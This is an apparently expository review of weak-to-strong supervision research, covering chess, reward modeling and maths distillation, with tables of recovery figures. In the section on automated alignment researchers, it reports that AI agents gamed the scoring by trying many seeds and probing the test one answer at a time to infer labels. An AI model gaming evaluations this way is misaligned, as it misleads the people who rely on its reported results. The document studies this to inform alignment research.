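The starting score is a harder baseline to beat in chess than in text, where prompting worked badly at most model sizes. Ruoss and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general-purpose language model, solved 66.5% of their puzzles from move lists without finetuning on puzzles. The starting score probably still understates a model's underlying chess ability, because it learned during pretraining to predict the moves people made, which were not always the best ones.

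Burns and colleagues found that larger models had higher starting scores. After training on 50,000 weak labels, some large students of much weaker supervisors ended up below their own starting scores.

PGR can hide this harm. Suppose the supervisor solves 30% of the puzzles and the ceiling model solves 60%, while the pretrained student solves 45% before training on weak labels and 40% after. PGR is 33%, which looks like partial success. Splitting it into the two terms introduced earlier gives +50% for the starting position and −17% for the training, because the student solved more puzzles without it.

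The harm should also grow with student size under the smallest supervisors. Students of these supervisors finished at roughly the same accuracy regardless of size, but larger students had higher starting scores. Once students are large enough to start above that final accuracy, larger ones lose more accuracy.

Naive finetuning pulls the student towards the supervisor's move even when the student already favors the right one. Larger students copied the supervisor less often, as on text, but they did not necessarily play better moves. Finetuning on thousands of poor moves may also weaken the student's play overall, because a model that continues game records has to predict the moves of whoever is playing. Burns and colleagues did not test this explanation.

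Probes on the text tasks showed that a student's activations can hold more than its answers reflect. If the same is true in chess, the weak labels suppress the student's ability rather than erase it. The training recipe may also have made the drop worse, because five passes without early stopping gave the student more time to learn its supervisor's mistakes.

### Training on easy puzzles with correct labels

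As they did for text, Burns and colleagues trained models on easy puzzles with correct labels, which separates the effect of easy examples from that of wrong labels. They varied the maximum rating of the training puzzles from 800 to 1300 in steps of 100, and trained on 50,000 puzzles from below each cutoff, except at 800, where they used 25,000 because too few puzzles were that easy. They tested the models on all puzzles and separately on those rated 2000 or higher.

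The models performed well on average across the whole test set and beat their starting scores, even when they had trained only on puzzles rated 800 or lower. The gains extended to puzzles harder than those in training, often up to a rating of 1500 or more. On puzzles rated 2000 or higher, the models did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

Training on correct labels for very easy puzzles raised a model's overall accuracy, while training on labels from a much weaker supervisor could lower it. This suggests that wrong labels, more than a shortage of hard puzzles, explain why some weakly supervised students fell below their starting scores. But wrong labels cannot be the only cause of harm, because accuracy on the hardest puzzles sometimes fell even when every label was correct. Training on easy puzzles seems to shift a model towards the kind of move that solves them.

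This limits what better handling of label errors could achieve. If the supervisor's correct labels were mostly on easy puzzles, a student that learned only from those labels would improve on easy and medium puzzles but not on hard ones. The ceiling model trains on correct answers at every difficulty, so it can improve on hard puzzles too. If larger models gain more from training on hard puzzles, PGR could fall with student size even when students imitate no errors.

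The ratings are an imperfect measure of how difficult the puzzles are for the models. They reflect how hard the whole solution is for people, but the models had to find only the first move. A puzzle that is hard for people may also be easy for a language model.

### Bootstrapping

Since PGR was high for small gaps and low for large ones, Burns and colleagues tried crossing a large gap in several small steps. Bootstrapping passes the supervision up a chain of models of increasing size. On chess they did this in three steps, with two intermediate models:

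1. The smallest model trains on 50,000 puzzles with correct answers, then labels 50,000 new ones.
2. A somewhat larger pretrained model trains on those labels, then labels another 50,000 new puzzles.
3. A third, larger model trains on the second model's labels and labels a further 50,000.
4. The largest model, which is the final student, trains on the third model's labels.

Only the smallest model needs correct answers. The final student trains on 50,000 weak labels, the same number as in the direct method, but the whole chain needs three times as many unlabeled puzzles.

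To see how this might help, suppose that the smallest model solves 20% of the puzzles and the other three have ceilings of 30%, 40% and 50%. If each step recovers 40% of the gap between the current supervisor and the next ceiling, the models reach 24%, 30.4% and 38.2%, and the last has a PGR of 61% relative to the original supervisor. If training the largest model directly under the smallest recovers only 10% of the gap, the largest model reaches 23%.

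Bootstrapping improved PGR on chess, most of all for the larger students. Accuracy levelled off under direct training as the gap between student and supervisor widened, but it kept rising with student size under bootstrapping. Large students could therefore recover more from a small supervisor's labels than they did under direct training.

In preliminary experiments on the other two tasks, bootstrapping gave only small improvements on text classification and none on reward modeling. Burns and colleagues explain this by the original curves for those tasks, where PGR rose or stayed roughly constant as the gap widened, so small steps had no advantage over a large one.

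This explanation works well for text. If each small step in the example above recovers 20% of its gap and the single large step recovers 50%, the chain ends at 30.5% and direct training at 35%.

This explanation works less well for reward modeling, because a chain should still help if PGR is the same for every gap. The last step starts from a better supervisor than the original one, so recovering the same share of the remaining gap brings the student closer to its ceiling. With a PGR of 10% throughout, the chain in the example would reach 25.6% and direct training 23%. Such a small gain might not show up in a preliminary experiment. Intermediate models may also be worse supervisors than their accuracy suggests. The PGRs in the original sweep came from supervisors trained on correct labels, whereas an intermediate model in a chain has trained on weak labels and may pass on mistakes it learned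 from them. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) later found in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation* that bootstrapping also failed in mathematical reasoning, where chains of models did slightly worse than a single direct step.

### Open models do not show a steady fall

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) tests weak supervision on chess puzzles with two families of open models, Qwen3 and OLMo2. In each family, the smallest model supervised students of its own size and larger. The paper is mainly about a method for selecting reliable weak labels, but it also includes a baseline in which students were trained on 50,000 randomly chosen weak labels.

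| Supervisor | Student | Supervisor w | Student s | Ceiling c | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.6B | 6.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% | 46% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.7B | 6.9% | 22.1% | 23.0% | 94% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 4B | 6.9% | 27.0% | 36.3% | 68% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 8B | 6.9% | 33.7% | 37.0% | 89% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 14B | 6.9% | 38.1% | 39.9% | 95% |
| OLMo2 1B | 1B | 28.5% | 34.7% | 37.7% | 67% |
| OLMo2 1B | 7B | 28.5% | 37.0% | 52.9% | 35% |
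| OLMo2 1B | 13B | 28.5% | 38.3% | 54.5% | 38% |

Unlike in the 2023 result, PGR for the Qwen3 models dips at 4 billion parameters, where the ceiling jumps by 13 points, and then climbs to 95%. The students' accuracy rises at every size, with no sign of the flattening that Burns and colleagues saw under their smallest supervisors.

The OLMo2 results look more like the earlier ones. As the student grew from 1 to 7 billion parameters, the ceiling's lead over the supervisor grew from 9.2 to 24.4 points, but the student's lead grew only from 6.2 to 8.5, so PGR roughly halved. PGR stayed about level at larger sizes, so the decline is a single drop, and it starts from a student the same size as its supervisor. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report a gentler decline, from 92% to 70%, because they measure recovery from the untrained student's score, which was zero, instead of from the supervisor's.

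The low Qwen3 ceilings at the larger sizes might have inflated PGR. With the label-picking method, the 14-billion-parameter student reached 44.1%, above its supposed ceiling of 39.9%, and adding bootstrapping raised its score to 48.2%. If the ceiling at each size is instead the best score any method achieved, the PGRs for the three largest students are 67%, 81% and 76%. These PGRs are lower at the largest sizes but still don't fall steadily as the student grows.

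Students became surprisingly accurate given such poor labels. The Qwen3 supervisor solved only 6.9% of the puzzles, so more than nine in ten of its randomly chosen labels were probably wrong, yet the largest student reached 38.1%. It cannot have learned that much chess from the labels alone, so much of its skill must have come from pretraining. The wrong labels may also have been spread over so many different moves that they partly cancelled out.

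Several differences from the 2023 experiment could explain why this one gave a different curve:

- **Supervisor training.** Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained their supervisors on only 10,000 puzzles. The same Qwen3 model more than doubled its accuracy, to 14.9%, when it trained on 50,000 correct labels. Many of the supervisor's mistakes may therefore reflect too little training, and such mistakes could be less regular and harder to imitate than those of a fully trained small model.
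- **Student training.** The students made one pass over the weak labels instead of five, which gave them less opportunity to learn the mistakes. They also trained with LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.
- **Prompt format.** The prompts listed the pieces and their squares instead of the moves of the game. Pretrained models scored 0% on them, often because they failed to write a valid move at all. The experiment therefore could not detect the kind of harm seen in 2023, where students fell below a starting score that was already high.

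Because the starting score was zero, a more useful comparison is with a student trained directly on a small set of correct labels. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student scored slightly higher when trained on 10,000 correct labels, the number used to train the supervisor, than on 50,000 weak labels (28.4% against 27.0%). The 1.7-billion-parameter student did better with the weak labels, scoring 22.1% against 18.6% with the correct ones.

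Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tested bootstrapping with unfiltered labels. Compared with direct training, it raised accuracy by 3.1 points for the 4-billion-parameter student, 0.5 for the 8-billion and 1.0 for the 14-billion. Direct training had already brought the two largest students to within about 3 points of their ceilings, so bootstrapping could add little.

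## Reward modeling: recovery stays low at every student size

Reward modeling is closer than text classification or chess to the problem that motivated the 2023 experiments. Chatbot developers train a reward model on people's choices between replies, then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Burns and colleagues used comparisons that OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap, and larger students did not recover a larger share. The experiment did not include the reinforcement learning step.

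### How a reward model compares two replies

A reward model takes a conversation and one candidate reply as input and outputs a single number, the reply's score. To build one, the OpenAI group replaced the last layer of a language model with a layer that has one output. They compared two replies by running the model once on each and converting the difference in scores to a probability. If the replies score r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the second is

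p = 1 / (1 + exp(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores give a 50% probability that the second reply is preferred. If the second reply scores 1 point higher, the probability is 73%, and if it scores 3 points higher, the probability is 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both scores does not change the probability.

Each supervisor trained on half of the human comparisons and labeled the other half. The weak label for a comparison is the supervisor's value of p, a soft label like those in the text experiments. If the supervisor scores two replies at 0.4 and 1.4, the weak label is 0.73, and the student's loss is lowest when its two scores also differ by 1.

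Accuracy is the share of test comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the reply the person preferred. Each comparison has two possible answers, so random guessing scores 50%, as on the text datasets. The number of possible answers and the type of label therefore cannot explain why students recovered much less here than on text.

### A flat curve near 10%

PGR almost never exceeded 20%, even when the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor. In chess, such pairs sometimes recovered more than 40%. PGR stayed roughly constant as the student grew. These results may not include the largest students, because the paper's summary comparison uses a "GPT-3.5-level" student for reward modeling and GPT-4 for the other two tasks.

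Student accuracy can rise with size even when PGR stays flat. Suppose a supervisor scores 60%, and the ceilings for three students of increasing size are 65%, 70% and 75%. If every student recovers 10% of the gap between the supervisor's score and its own ceiling, they score 60.5%, 61% and 61.5%. Accuracy rises by only 1 point from the smallest student to the largest, while the ceiling rises by 10.

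Larger students agreed with their supervisors less, as they did on text and chess, but lower agreement does not necessarily increase a student's lead over its supervisor. For example, if a small student rejects 10% of the supervisor's answers, of which 5.5 points are wrong answers and 4.5 are right ones, it beats the supervisor by one point. A larger student that rejects 15%, of which 8 points are wrong answers and 7 are right ones, also beats it by one point.

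### Overfitting to the weak labels

The reward models could overfit to the supervisor even though they trained on each comparison only once. Models usually overfit by memorizing their training examples, which tends to take several passes over the data, but a student can also learn a mistake the supervisor makes regularly from early comparisons and repeat it on new ones.

Burns and colleagues tracked the students' accuracy on human labels during training. Accuracy typically rose until the end when student and supervisor were close in size, but when the gap was large, it often rose at first and then fell well before the student finished its single pass over the training data.

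To estimate how much performance was lost by training too long, the researchers compared each student's final accuracy with its best accuracy during training. Finding that best point requires correct labels, so stopping there is not a usable method of weak supervision. Doing so raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modeling and about 15 on text. Both figures are probably slight overestimates, since the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. The researchers report no such figure for chess.

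The difference in stopping rules explains little of the contrast between the two curves. For text, stopping based on held-out weak labels added only about 5 of the 15 points. The reward models had no early stopping, but even ideal stopping would have raised a typical PGR from about 10% to 15%, still well below most of the text results.

Overfitting may still have affected the shape of the reward-modeling curve. The 5-point figure summarizes all the pairs of models, but accuracy fell mainly at large gaps. Ideal stopping should therefore help large students more than small ones, and some of the benefit of a larger student may have been lost during training. On text tasks, the confidence loss reduced overfitting: at large gaps, ideal stopping added 15 points of PGR to naive finetuning but only about 5 to training with the confidence loss. This suggests one way to limit overfitting in reward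 modeling without correct labels.

### Training on the replies before the labels

PGR might also be low because the quality that raters care about is not very salient to the pretrained model. A language model can continue almost any text, good or bad, without representing how much a ChatGPT rater would like a reply.

Burns and colleagues tried to increase salience with a step they call generative finetuning. Before training the student on weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of the conversations and replies in the comparison data. They ignored the human preferences and included the replies that raters had ranked worst, so the text did not directly reveal which replies people had chosen. The idea came from earlier work in which a language model trained on product reviews developed a clear internal representation of whether a review was positive.

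Generative finetuning raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points. It also improved models trained on correct labels, so the researchers gave it to the ceiling models before computing PGR. In the main version of the experiment, however, the supervisors did not get it, and this alone could raise PGR. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 61% and the ceiling 70%, PGR is 10%. Adding 2 points to both the student and the ceiling gives 63% and 72%, and PGR rises to 25%, even if the student makes no better use of its labels. The researchers therefore ran another version in which the supervisors also got generative finetuning. PGR still improved, so the supervisors' lack of generative finetuning cannot be the whole explanation.

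A second concern is that some of the replies were written by people or by models stronger than the student, so predicting them may have taught the student something about good replies that the supervisor did not know. Using only replies from weaker models would remove this advantage, but the researchers left that for later work.

Generative finetuning and ideal stopping together raised PGR to about 30% to 40%, comparable with naive finetuning on the other two tasks. Ideal stopping uses correct labels to choose the stopping point, so this figure is an estimate of what better methods might achieve. Still, it suggests that much of the shortfall came from how the students were trained, and that reward models can recover well over 10% of the gap.

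### Whether preference labels limit the ceiling

Burns and colleagues left open why reward modeling did so much worse than text classification. One possible explanation is that people disagree about which reply is better. No model can predict inconsistent labels perfectly, so even a large model trained on human labels would have limited accuracy.

But random inconsistency does not by itself produce a low PGR. Suppose the supervisor, student and ceiling score 70%, 73% and 85% against perfectly consistent test labels, for a PGR of 20%. Randomly flipping 20% of the test labels changes the measured scores to 62%, 63.8% and 71%. The gaps shrink, but PGR is still 20%. Noise in the training labels could raise PGR by lowering the ceiling, but it would also harm the supervisor, so its net effect is uncertain. Either way, random noise should mainly make PGR less stable.

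Consistent preferences specific to one group of raters could lower PGR more. For example, a company might tell its raters to favor short replies or a certain kind of refusal. The ceiling model can learn these conventions from thousands of human labels. The student cannot have learned them in pretraining, and it cannot learn them from a supervisor that learned them poorly. It would then have no way to recover part of the ceiling model's lead.

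Some evidence suggests that preference datasets contain such conventions. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one public helpfulness or harmlessness dataset and tested them on others of the same kind. Even models trained on correct labels from the first dataset scored an average of 5.2 points lower than models trained on correct labels from the dataset used for testing. Some of what a ceiling model learns is therefore specific to its dataset. Different rating conventions are only one possible cause, because the datasets also differ in prompts and in the style and length of replies.

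In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, treating the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. The labels come from people's votes rather than from a smaller model, so the experiment gives some evidence about how the ceiling changes with model size but none about recovery.

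The researchers' tests included objective and subjective comparisons. In objective tests, one reply is correct and the other is wrong. In subjective tests, the label records which reply was preferred by visitors to a chatbot comparison site, trained annotators or GPT-4. As training data grew, the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six objective tests, the 7-billion model improved weakly on two, and the 1.5-billion model improved on none. On the subjective tests, more data soon stopped helping at every size, and the 7-billion and 72-billion models performed about equally.

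Part of that flat result comes from style, because some raters favored long or heavily formatted replies and the larger models relied less on length and formatting. After a statistical adjustment for style, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on all the subjective tests except GPT-4's preferences, where it remained slightly behind. Larger models may therefore be better judges of content even where their raw results show no clear trend.

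Wang and colleagues also finetuned the same two model sizes on about 800,000 preference pairs without the StackExchange training, which is closer to a ceiling run. Adjusted for style, accuracy on the site visitors' preferences rose from 66.2% at 7 billion parameters to 68.1% at 72 billion. Accuracy on GPT-4's helpfulness judgements rose from 78.7% to 79.3%. Accuracy at picking the correct answer to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, rose much more, from 68.0% to 79.0%. However, accuracy on one set of mathematics problems rose by only 0.4 points.

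A slowly rising ceiling cannot explain why PGR stays near 10% unless the students also barely improve. But it makes the choice of preference data important, because comparisons of mathematical answers could produce a different curve from comparisons of tone.

Human labels may not even set an upper limit on the student's performance. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a small model on a minority of human comparisons and used it to label the rest. They then trained larger chatbots on either these weak labels or the human labels for the same comparisons. A 125M-parameter OPT model labeled data for a 1.3B one, and a 0.5B Qwen model labeled data for a 7B one. Averaged over the two pairs, training on the most confident 30% of weak labels worked better than training on all the human labels. On two of the three datasets,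 training on all the weak labels also worked better than training on the human ones.

A small model may smooth out inconsistent human choices, which would explain why its labels were more useful. But Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and they measured success with a separate reward model that scored the chatbots' replies. That reward model might share some of the small model's preferences. Their result is a reason to doubt that human labels define the best possible performance, but it cannot be converted into a PGR.

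### Recovery varies widely in newer experiments

Le and colleagues also found that naive finetuning can do much better on public preference data than it did on OpenAI's. In the Llama family, a supervisor with 1 billion parameters labeled comparisons for a student with 8 billion. In the Qwen3 family, the supervisor had 1.7 billion parameters and the student had 8 billion. The table gives accuracy on the dataset used for training, averaged over three runs.

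| Dataset | Llama w | Llama s | Llama c | Llama PGR | Qwen3 w | Qwen3 s | Qwen3 c | Qwen3 PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.03% | 75.74% | 79.34% | 32% | 75.74% | 72.68% | 79.23% | −88% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 69.47% | 72.60% | 72.64% | 99% | 71.05% | 71.50% | 71.31% | 173% |
| UltraFeedback | 74.94% | 76.68% | 77.31% | 73% | 76.97% | 76.56% | 77.43% | −89% |
| Anthropic Harmless | 70.02% | 73.11% | 72.54% | 123% | 71.80% | 73.28% | 72.72% | 161% |
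| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85.92% | 90.83% | 89.28% | 146% | 87.97% | 88.79% | 88.05% | about 1,000% |
| RAIL | 89.21% | 90.24% | 91.06% | 56% | 89.31% | 88.80% | 91.98% | −19% |

The extreme PGRs come from small denominators. The ceiling is never more than 5.3 points above the supervisor, and the difference is less than 1 point in four of the Qwen3 comparisons. Changes in accuracy are easier to interpret. The Llama students beat their supervisors on all six datasets, by an average of 2.6 points, when the average gap between supervisor and ceiling was 3.1 points. The Qwen3 students beat their supervisors on only three datasets and scored 0.2 points lower than them on average.

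In five of the twelve comparisons, the student beat its ceiling, which again suggests that training on human preference labels does not always give the best result. HelpSteer3 has the widest gap in both families, so small errors affect its PGRs the least. On this dataset, the Llama student recovered about a third of the gap, and the Qwen3 student fell 3.1 points below its supervisor.

The HelpSteer3 runs also test early stopping, this time using validation data from the same dataset. Early stopping increased the Llama student's lead over its supervisor from 1.7 to 2.5 points but made the Qwen3 student slightly worse. Penalizing large changes to the student's internal representations worked better. It increased the Llama student's lead to 3.6 points and brought the Qwen3 student from 3.1 points below its supervisor to 0.3 above. This fits the idea that training on weak labels can damage useful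 knowledge from pretraining, but the effect depends on the model family.

Both students have 8 billion parameters, so these results cannot show how recovery changes with student size. The two families also gave very different results at this size. In a sweep that mixed families, a reader could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of scale.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) includes students of different sizes, but it studies how well chatbots write replies, not how well reward models judge them. The student learns from text that the supervisor writes using contrastive decoding, which favors words that became more likely after the supervisor's preference training. This is meant to filter out some of the supervisor's flaws.

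The Qwen2.5 experiments include a supervisor with 1.5B parameters and students with 3B and 7B. The experimenters conclude that larger students gain more, citing a 7B student taught by a 3B supervisor that gained more than a 3B student taught by a 1.5B supervisor. That comparison changes both models, and the better supervisor could account for some of the difference, since a 7B student also gained more from a 7B supervisor than from the 1.5B one. Comparing the 3B and 7B students under the same 1.5B supervisor would isolate student size, but those results appear only in a plot.

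The outcome measure is also hard to compare with PGR. The experimenters reported how often GPT-4 preferred each chatbot's replies to those of a reference model. They had no student trained on correct labels to provide a ceiling, so a larger gain in win rate need not mean a larger PGR.

Training on complete replies can also lead to much closer imitation of the supervisor than training a reward model on preferences. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student was already a capable chatbot, but its average score fell from 35.2 to 23.4 when it simply trained on replies from a 3-billion-parameter supervisor that had not had the extra preference training. The supervisor scored 22.8. Some of the chess students also finished below their starting scores.

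### From 23% to 97% with one pair of models

The highest recovery on chat preferences comes from a project that used AI agents to search for better training methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reports the results, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the technical details. The supervisor was a Qwen1.5 chat model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion. Some of the test comparisons came from the datasets used for training, and the rest came from other datasets.

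Two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, including ordinary training on weak labels and training on only the most confident labels. Their best PGR was 0.23, only slightly above the highest values that naive finetuning usually reached in the 2023 sweep. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed and tested new methods. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

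Several of the agents' methods relied on the student's own judgement to correct the weak labels. One, with a PGR of 0.78, worked as follows:

1. The program asks the untrained student which of two replies is better, using several prompts and presenting the replies in both orders.
2. It estimates how reliable the supervisor is on different kinds of comparison, using the confidence of both models and whether they agree.
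3. It combines the two models' judgements into a corrected probability for each comparison.
4. It trains the student on the corrected labels, uses the trained student's predictions to correct the labels again, and repeats the training.

When the supervisor seems unreliable, the corrected label depends mostly on the student's judgement. This can only help if the pretrained student already has useful preferences that a prompt can bring out.

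The 0.97 result calls for some caution because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which let them choose methods that happened to do well on the test set. Some agents also tried many random seeds to find the luckiest run, or changed one answer at a time and used the resulting PGR to work out the correct label. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified entries that gamed the test, but repeated scoring could still have influenced which legitimate methods the agents kept.

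The best method also recovered performance on other tasks, which suggests that its gains were not specific to one test set. With retuned settings but the same design, it reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging computer code. The second method tested reached 0.75 on mathematics but did worse than the supervisor on code, where the student's untrained judgements were much less accurate.

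If the 0.97 is roughly right, preference data does not always lead to low recovery. The same supervisor and student could produce a PGR of 0.23 or nearly 1, depending on the method. A flat curve under naive finetuning therefore reflects the training method as well as the task, and another method might give a different curve.

Wen and colleagues also tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's production training system and a different set of helpfulness comparisons. The method improved the score by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical account identifies it as the one with a PGR of 0.78.

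The researchers think the trial failed because the base model's preferences between the two replies were too weak to correct many labels. They had asked it to answer with a single letter, and letting it reason first might have drawn out clearer judgements. Its preferences before training would also be weak if the qualities that raters value were not very salient to it. The same problem might have held back the students in the 2023 experiment.

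The results for the 4-billion-parameter student and Sonnet 4 don't establish that recovery falls with size, because the comparison data and the training system changed along with the student. The report also gives no supervisor score or ceiling from which to calculate a PGR for Sonnet 4. The original pair provides only one point, a PGR of 0.23 at 4 billion parameters, which is compatible with a PGR of either 0.10 or 0.50 at 14 billion.

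Measuring a trend would require training students of several sizes under the same 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor. The experimenter would also have to decide whether to keep the method fixed or retune it for each student, because a method developed on the 4-billion-parameter model might favor students of about that size. Wen and colleagues warn that methods found on small models may not work on large ones, and that methods that depend on a large model's untrained judgement may fail on small ones.

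## Mathematical reasoning: one small teacher and students up to 14 billion parameters

In mathematics, Bao and colleagues trained students of several sizes under one small supervisor, the largest with 28 times the supervisor's parameters. PGR calculated from their scores is about 55% for the student with 1.5 billion parameters, 64% at 3 billion, and 80% at both 7 and 14 billion. PGR also rises with student size on text classification, but in mathematics the whole rise is due to the larger students being able to solve most of the test problems before the supervisor had any influence on them.

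All the models belong to the Qwen2.5 family. Bao and colleagues first finetuned each one on general instructions to answer questions in a chat format. They then trained the 0.5B model by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes solutions to problems and training makes the kinds that end in a correct answer more likely. They used 14,800 problems for training and 6,300 for testing, drawn from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Reinforcement learning raised the 0.5B model's accuracy from about 17% to 39.8%. The trained 0.5B model is the weak supervisor, or "teacher" in the literature on distillation. The larger models are the students, and each student's ceiling is the accuracy it reaches when trained with the same reinforcement learning.

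### On-policy distillation step by step

A solution to a mathematics problem is a long text, so there are two ways to learn from a teacher. The student can copy solutions that the teacher has written, or the teacher can score solutions that the student has written. On-policy distillation does the second:

1. The student writes a solution to a training problem, picking each token at random according to its own probabilities.
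2. The teacher takes the problem and the student's text as input. For each token, it computes the probability that it would have given to that token at that point.
3. The training program gives each token a reward, which is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. The program adjusts the student so that tokens with positive rewards become more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely.
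5. The adjusted student writes new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. If the teacher gives it 0.1 and the student 0.4, the reward is about −1.39. Each token receives credit only for its own reward, regardless of what follows in the solution. The program never checks whether the final answer is right, so information about correct answers comes only from the teacher's earlier training.

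At any point in the text, let p(v) be the student's probability for token v and q(v) the teacher's. The student's average reward there is

−KL(p‖q) = −Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v))

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. This is never positive, and it reaches zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. On-policy distillation therefore has the same end point as naive finetuning: a student that maximizes its reward has become a copy of the teacher. Any lead over the teacher has to come from stopping short of that.

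In off-policy distillation, or copying, the teacher writes the solutions and the student learns to predict them token by token, including the small teacher's choice of method and arithmetic mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student starts from its own approach and the teacher only changes the probabilities of individual tokens. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, point to another weakness of copying. The student trains on the teacher's text, but in a test it has to continue its own, which may contain kinds of mistakes it never saw in training.

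### Recovery under the 0.5B teacher

Bao and colleagues do not publish PGRs, so those in the table are calculated from their scores, with w = 39.8% throughout. The last two columns split each PGR into the part due to the starting score and the part added by training. These parts may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Student | Starting score z | Peak score s | Ceiling c | PGR | Due to starting score | Added by training |
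|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 38.8% | 53.0% | 63.6% | 55% | −4% | +60% |
| 3B | 53.2% | 61.4% | 73.6% | 64% | +40% | +24% |
| 7B | 61.0% | 72.7% | about 81% | about 80% | +51% | +28% |
| 14B | 72.6% | 77.7% | about 87% | about 80% | +69% | +11% |

The ceilings for the 7B and 14B students appear only in plots, but the paper's text allows a close estimate. Each student taught by an expert of its own size peaked within half a point of its ceiling. The 7B student peaked between 80.3% and 81.9%, and the 14B student at 87.3%. The true PGR is therefore between 77% and 82% at 7B and between 79% and 81% at 14B.

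The sweep also includes a student the same size as the teacher. It scored within half a point of the teacher, so there is no gap to recover and its PGR is not meaningful.

Rising accuracy near the top of the scale can inflate PGR, but this explains only part of the rise. Calculated in log-odds, the four PGRs are about 55%, 61%, 75% and 71%, so PGR still climbs up to 7 billion parameters, then dips slightly instead of levelling off.

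Each student's score is its best result on the test problems at any point in training, while the ceilings are final scores. This overstates the students' performance relative to the ceilings, most of all under this teacher, because students of the 0.5B model showed the clearest decline after their peaks. Where accuracy fell, the average reward kept rising, so the students were still moving towards the teacher's preferences while getting worse at mathematics. The decline did not appear in early runs on a different training system, and Bao and colleagues suspect that less precise arithmetic in the optimizer had hidden it.

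With a stronger teacher, the 1.5B expert that scores 63.6%, PGR works out to roughly 70% to 80% for students of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, with no clear trend. The rise from 55% to 80% is therefore specific to the smallest teacher, and about a third of it occurs between the 1.5B and 3B students.

### What the students could do beforehand

The 14B student began at 72.6%, nearly 33 points above its teacher. The 1.5B student began slightly below the teacher, so everything it recovered came from training. From the 1.5B student to the 14B student, the part of PGR due to the starting score rises by 73 percentage points, and the part added by training falls by 49.

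The teacher still helped large students. From the smallest student to the largest, training added 14.2, 8.2, 11.7 and 5.1 points, but larger students had fewer errors to correct. Training removed 23%, 18%, 30% and 19% of the errors each student made at the start, with no trend by size. The teacher fails three problems in five, yet training with it removed about a fifth of the errors of the largest student, which initially failed only one in four.

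A small teacher cannot supply answers to problems it cannot solve, so it is not obvious how it helps a larger student. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) reports an experiment on students of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, with the training problems split by whether the teachers could solve them. Distillation from a teacher with extra post-training worked even when that teacher had failed every training problem. Distillation from a teacher trained by the same recipe as the student did little, even when that teacher had solved them all. The experimenters conclude that the student picks up a general way of reasoning and that the correctness of the teacher's answers hardly matters.

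This fits the mathematics sweep well, because the 0.5B teacher had been through reinforcement learning and none of its students had. Bao and colleagues tested the models by sampling every token at random from the full range of possibilities, so an occasional unlikely token can spoil a good solution. Some of what the teacher passed on may therefore be a less erratic choice of tokens, which would raise a student's score without improving its understanding of mathematics. Bao and colleagues did not separate this effect from better reasoning.

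### Copying the teacher's solutions

Copying the teacher's solutions worked much worse than on-policy distillation for large students. The 0.5B teacher wrote five solutions to each training problem, and the students trained on them for five passes. The 14B student peaked at about 49%, which was 28.4 points lower than with on-policy distillation and 23 points below its starting score. Its PGR is still 20% because 49% is above the teacher's 39.8%. When teacher and student were the same size, copying scored less than one point below on-policy distillation.

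Bao and colleagues also tried a short period of copying before on-policy distillation, a step known as a cold start. The students trained for one pass on the 0.5B teacher's answers to 20,000 other prompts, then went through the usual full on-policy training. The cold start lowered peak scores by 6.6 points at 3B, 15.7 at 7B and 19.4 at 14B.

| Student | Peak, on-policy only | Peak after cold start | PGR, on-policy only | PGR after cold start |
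|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 61.4% | 54.8% | 64% | 44% |
| 7B | 72.7% | 57.0% | about 80% | about 42% |
| 14B | 77.7% | 58.3% | about 80% | about 39% |

With the same teacher and students, adding a single pass of copying the teacher before on-policy training turns a rising PGR curve into one that is flat or slightly falling. Copying brought every student close to the teacher's score, which lowered the 14B student's score by 32 points. On-policy training then raised the 3B student slightly above its starting score, but left the 7B student 4 points below its starting score and the 14B student 14 points below. PGR rises without the copying step because the larger students start with higher scores, an advantage that copying removes.

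Li and colleagues recommend a cold start, which seems to contradict this. They found that it rescued runs where the student's likely next tokens overlapped too little with the teacher's for the scores to be useful. However, their main experiments used teachers that were larger and more accurate than their students. Copying pulls a student towards its teacher's level, so it should help only when the teacher is the stronger of the two.

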